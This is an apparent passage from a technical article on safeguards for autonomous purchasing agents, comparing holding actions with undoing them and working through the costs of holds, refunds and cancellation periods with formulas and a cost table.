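| RAC | Lets it through and assumes it has no side effects |

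RAC assumes that an action with no opposite is harmless. This avoids blocking actions such as printing a line of text, but RAC would also treat sending an email as harmless, because it has no opposite either. For a purchasing agent, holding unknown actions is the safer default.

Many agents have no undo system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, and that undoing outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

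### How delay defeats undo

When a step fails or the task ends, most of these systems decide whether to undo something. The order for twelve boxes would pass this check, because the supplier confirms it and no program reports an error. Undoing an action can replace holding it only if the bad effect becomes visible early enough to act before the reversal period ends.

If a company has 30 days to return a bearing and it fails on day 90, the failure comes too late to return it unless there was an early sign. If the bearing vibrates noticeably on day 7, the company has 23 days left to send it back. Similarly, if the company keeps snapshots for only two weeks, it can't use one to repair a record that someone finds to be wrong at the end of the quarter.

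Even before the deadline, undoing becomes harder as other people and programs act on the result. Patil and colleagues warned that late feedback can let further changes build on a mistake. Suppose the clerk notices a fault in the order database after 24 hours, when the agent has placed another 960 orders, 48 of them wrong. Restoring yesterday's snapshot would remove the 912 good orders from the records along with the 48 bad ones, and the suppliers would still ship all 960. The company has to find the 48 and cancel each one separately, which requires a record that links every order to its outcome.

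Other programs may also have reacted. If a mistaken sale makes stock look low, a reordering program may buy more. Cancelling the sale then leaves the company with too much stock unless someone also cancels the reorder. Stonebraker and colleagues call this cascading the backout, and point out that compensation alone doesn't guarantee the correct result when other jobs have run in the meantime. A longer delay leaves more of these reactions to trace, including some at companies that have no reason to cooperate.

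An undo cannot take back information that someone has already read. When the agent emailed the confidential drawing to five suppliers, a quick response could help only until somebody opened the email. A hold or a restriction on what the agent may send is therefore much more useful here than an undo.

### What a refund does to the value of a hold

The custom machine in the earlier example cost $50,000, had a 1% chance of being the wrong one, and justified a hold of about five hours. Now suppose the maker will take it back and refund 80%. The loss that nobody can recover, *L*, falls to $10,000, and the rule for the best hold gives

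h = (1/0.5) × ln(0.01 × 10,000 × 0.5 / 20) = 2 × ln(2.5) ≈ 1.8 hours

In that time the engineers would catch 60% of wrong orders. This prevents an expected loss of $60 and costs $37 in waiting, for a net gain of about $23. The engineers' review costs $30, however, and false alarms add about $10 per order, so the hold now loses money. The table compares the expected cost of each arrangement per order:

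| Arrangement | Unrecovered loss | Waiting | Review and false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hold, no refund | $500 | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| 5-hour hold, no refund | $41 | $100 | $40 | $181 |
| 1.8-hour hold, 80% refund | $40 | $37 | $40 | $117 |
| No hold, 80% refund | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

The right to a refund lowers the best available cost from $181 to $100, so the company should be willing to pay up to $81 more per order for it.

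The last row assumes that the company notices every wrong machine before the return period ends. If it may miss some, the loss to use in the rule is

L = full loss × (1 − share refunded × chance of noticing in time)

If the company notices only half of its mistakes in time, *L* is $30,000. A four-hour hold then reduces the expected cost from $300 to about $161, including the cost of review and false alarms. With these figures, the refund can replace the hold only if the company notices at least 94% of its mistakes in time, so a generous refund is a poor substitute for a hold when the evidence arrives late.

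A free cancellation period is better than either, because the engineers can review the order while the maker works on it. With five hours to cancel, they would still catch 92% of wrong orders, and good orders would no longer have to wait.

Sellers may withdraw these terms from a customer who uses them too often. The online store that Stonebraker and colleagues describe may reject a buyer who has returned too many purchases. If the filter company relied on returns to correct its agent, it would send back 48 orders a day.
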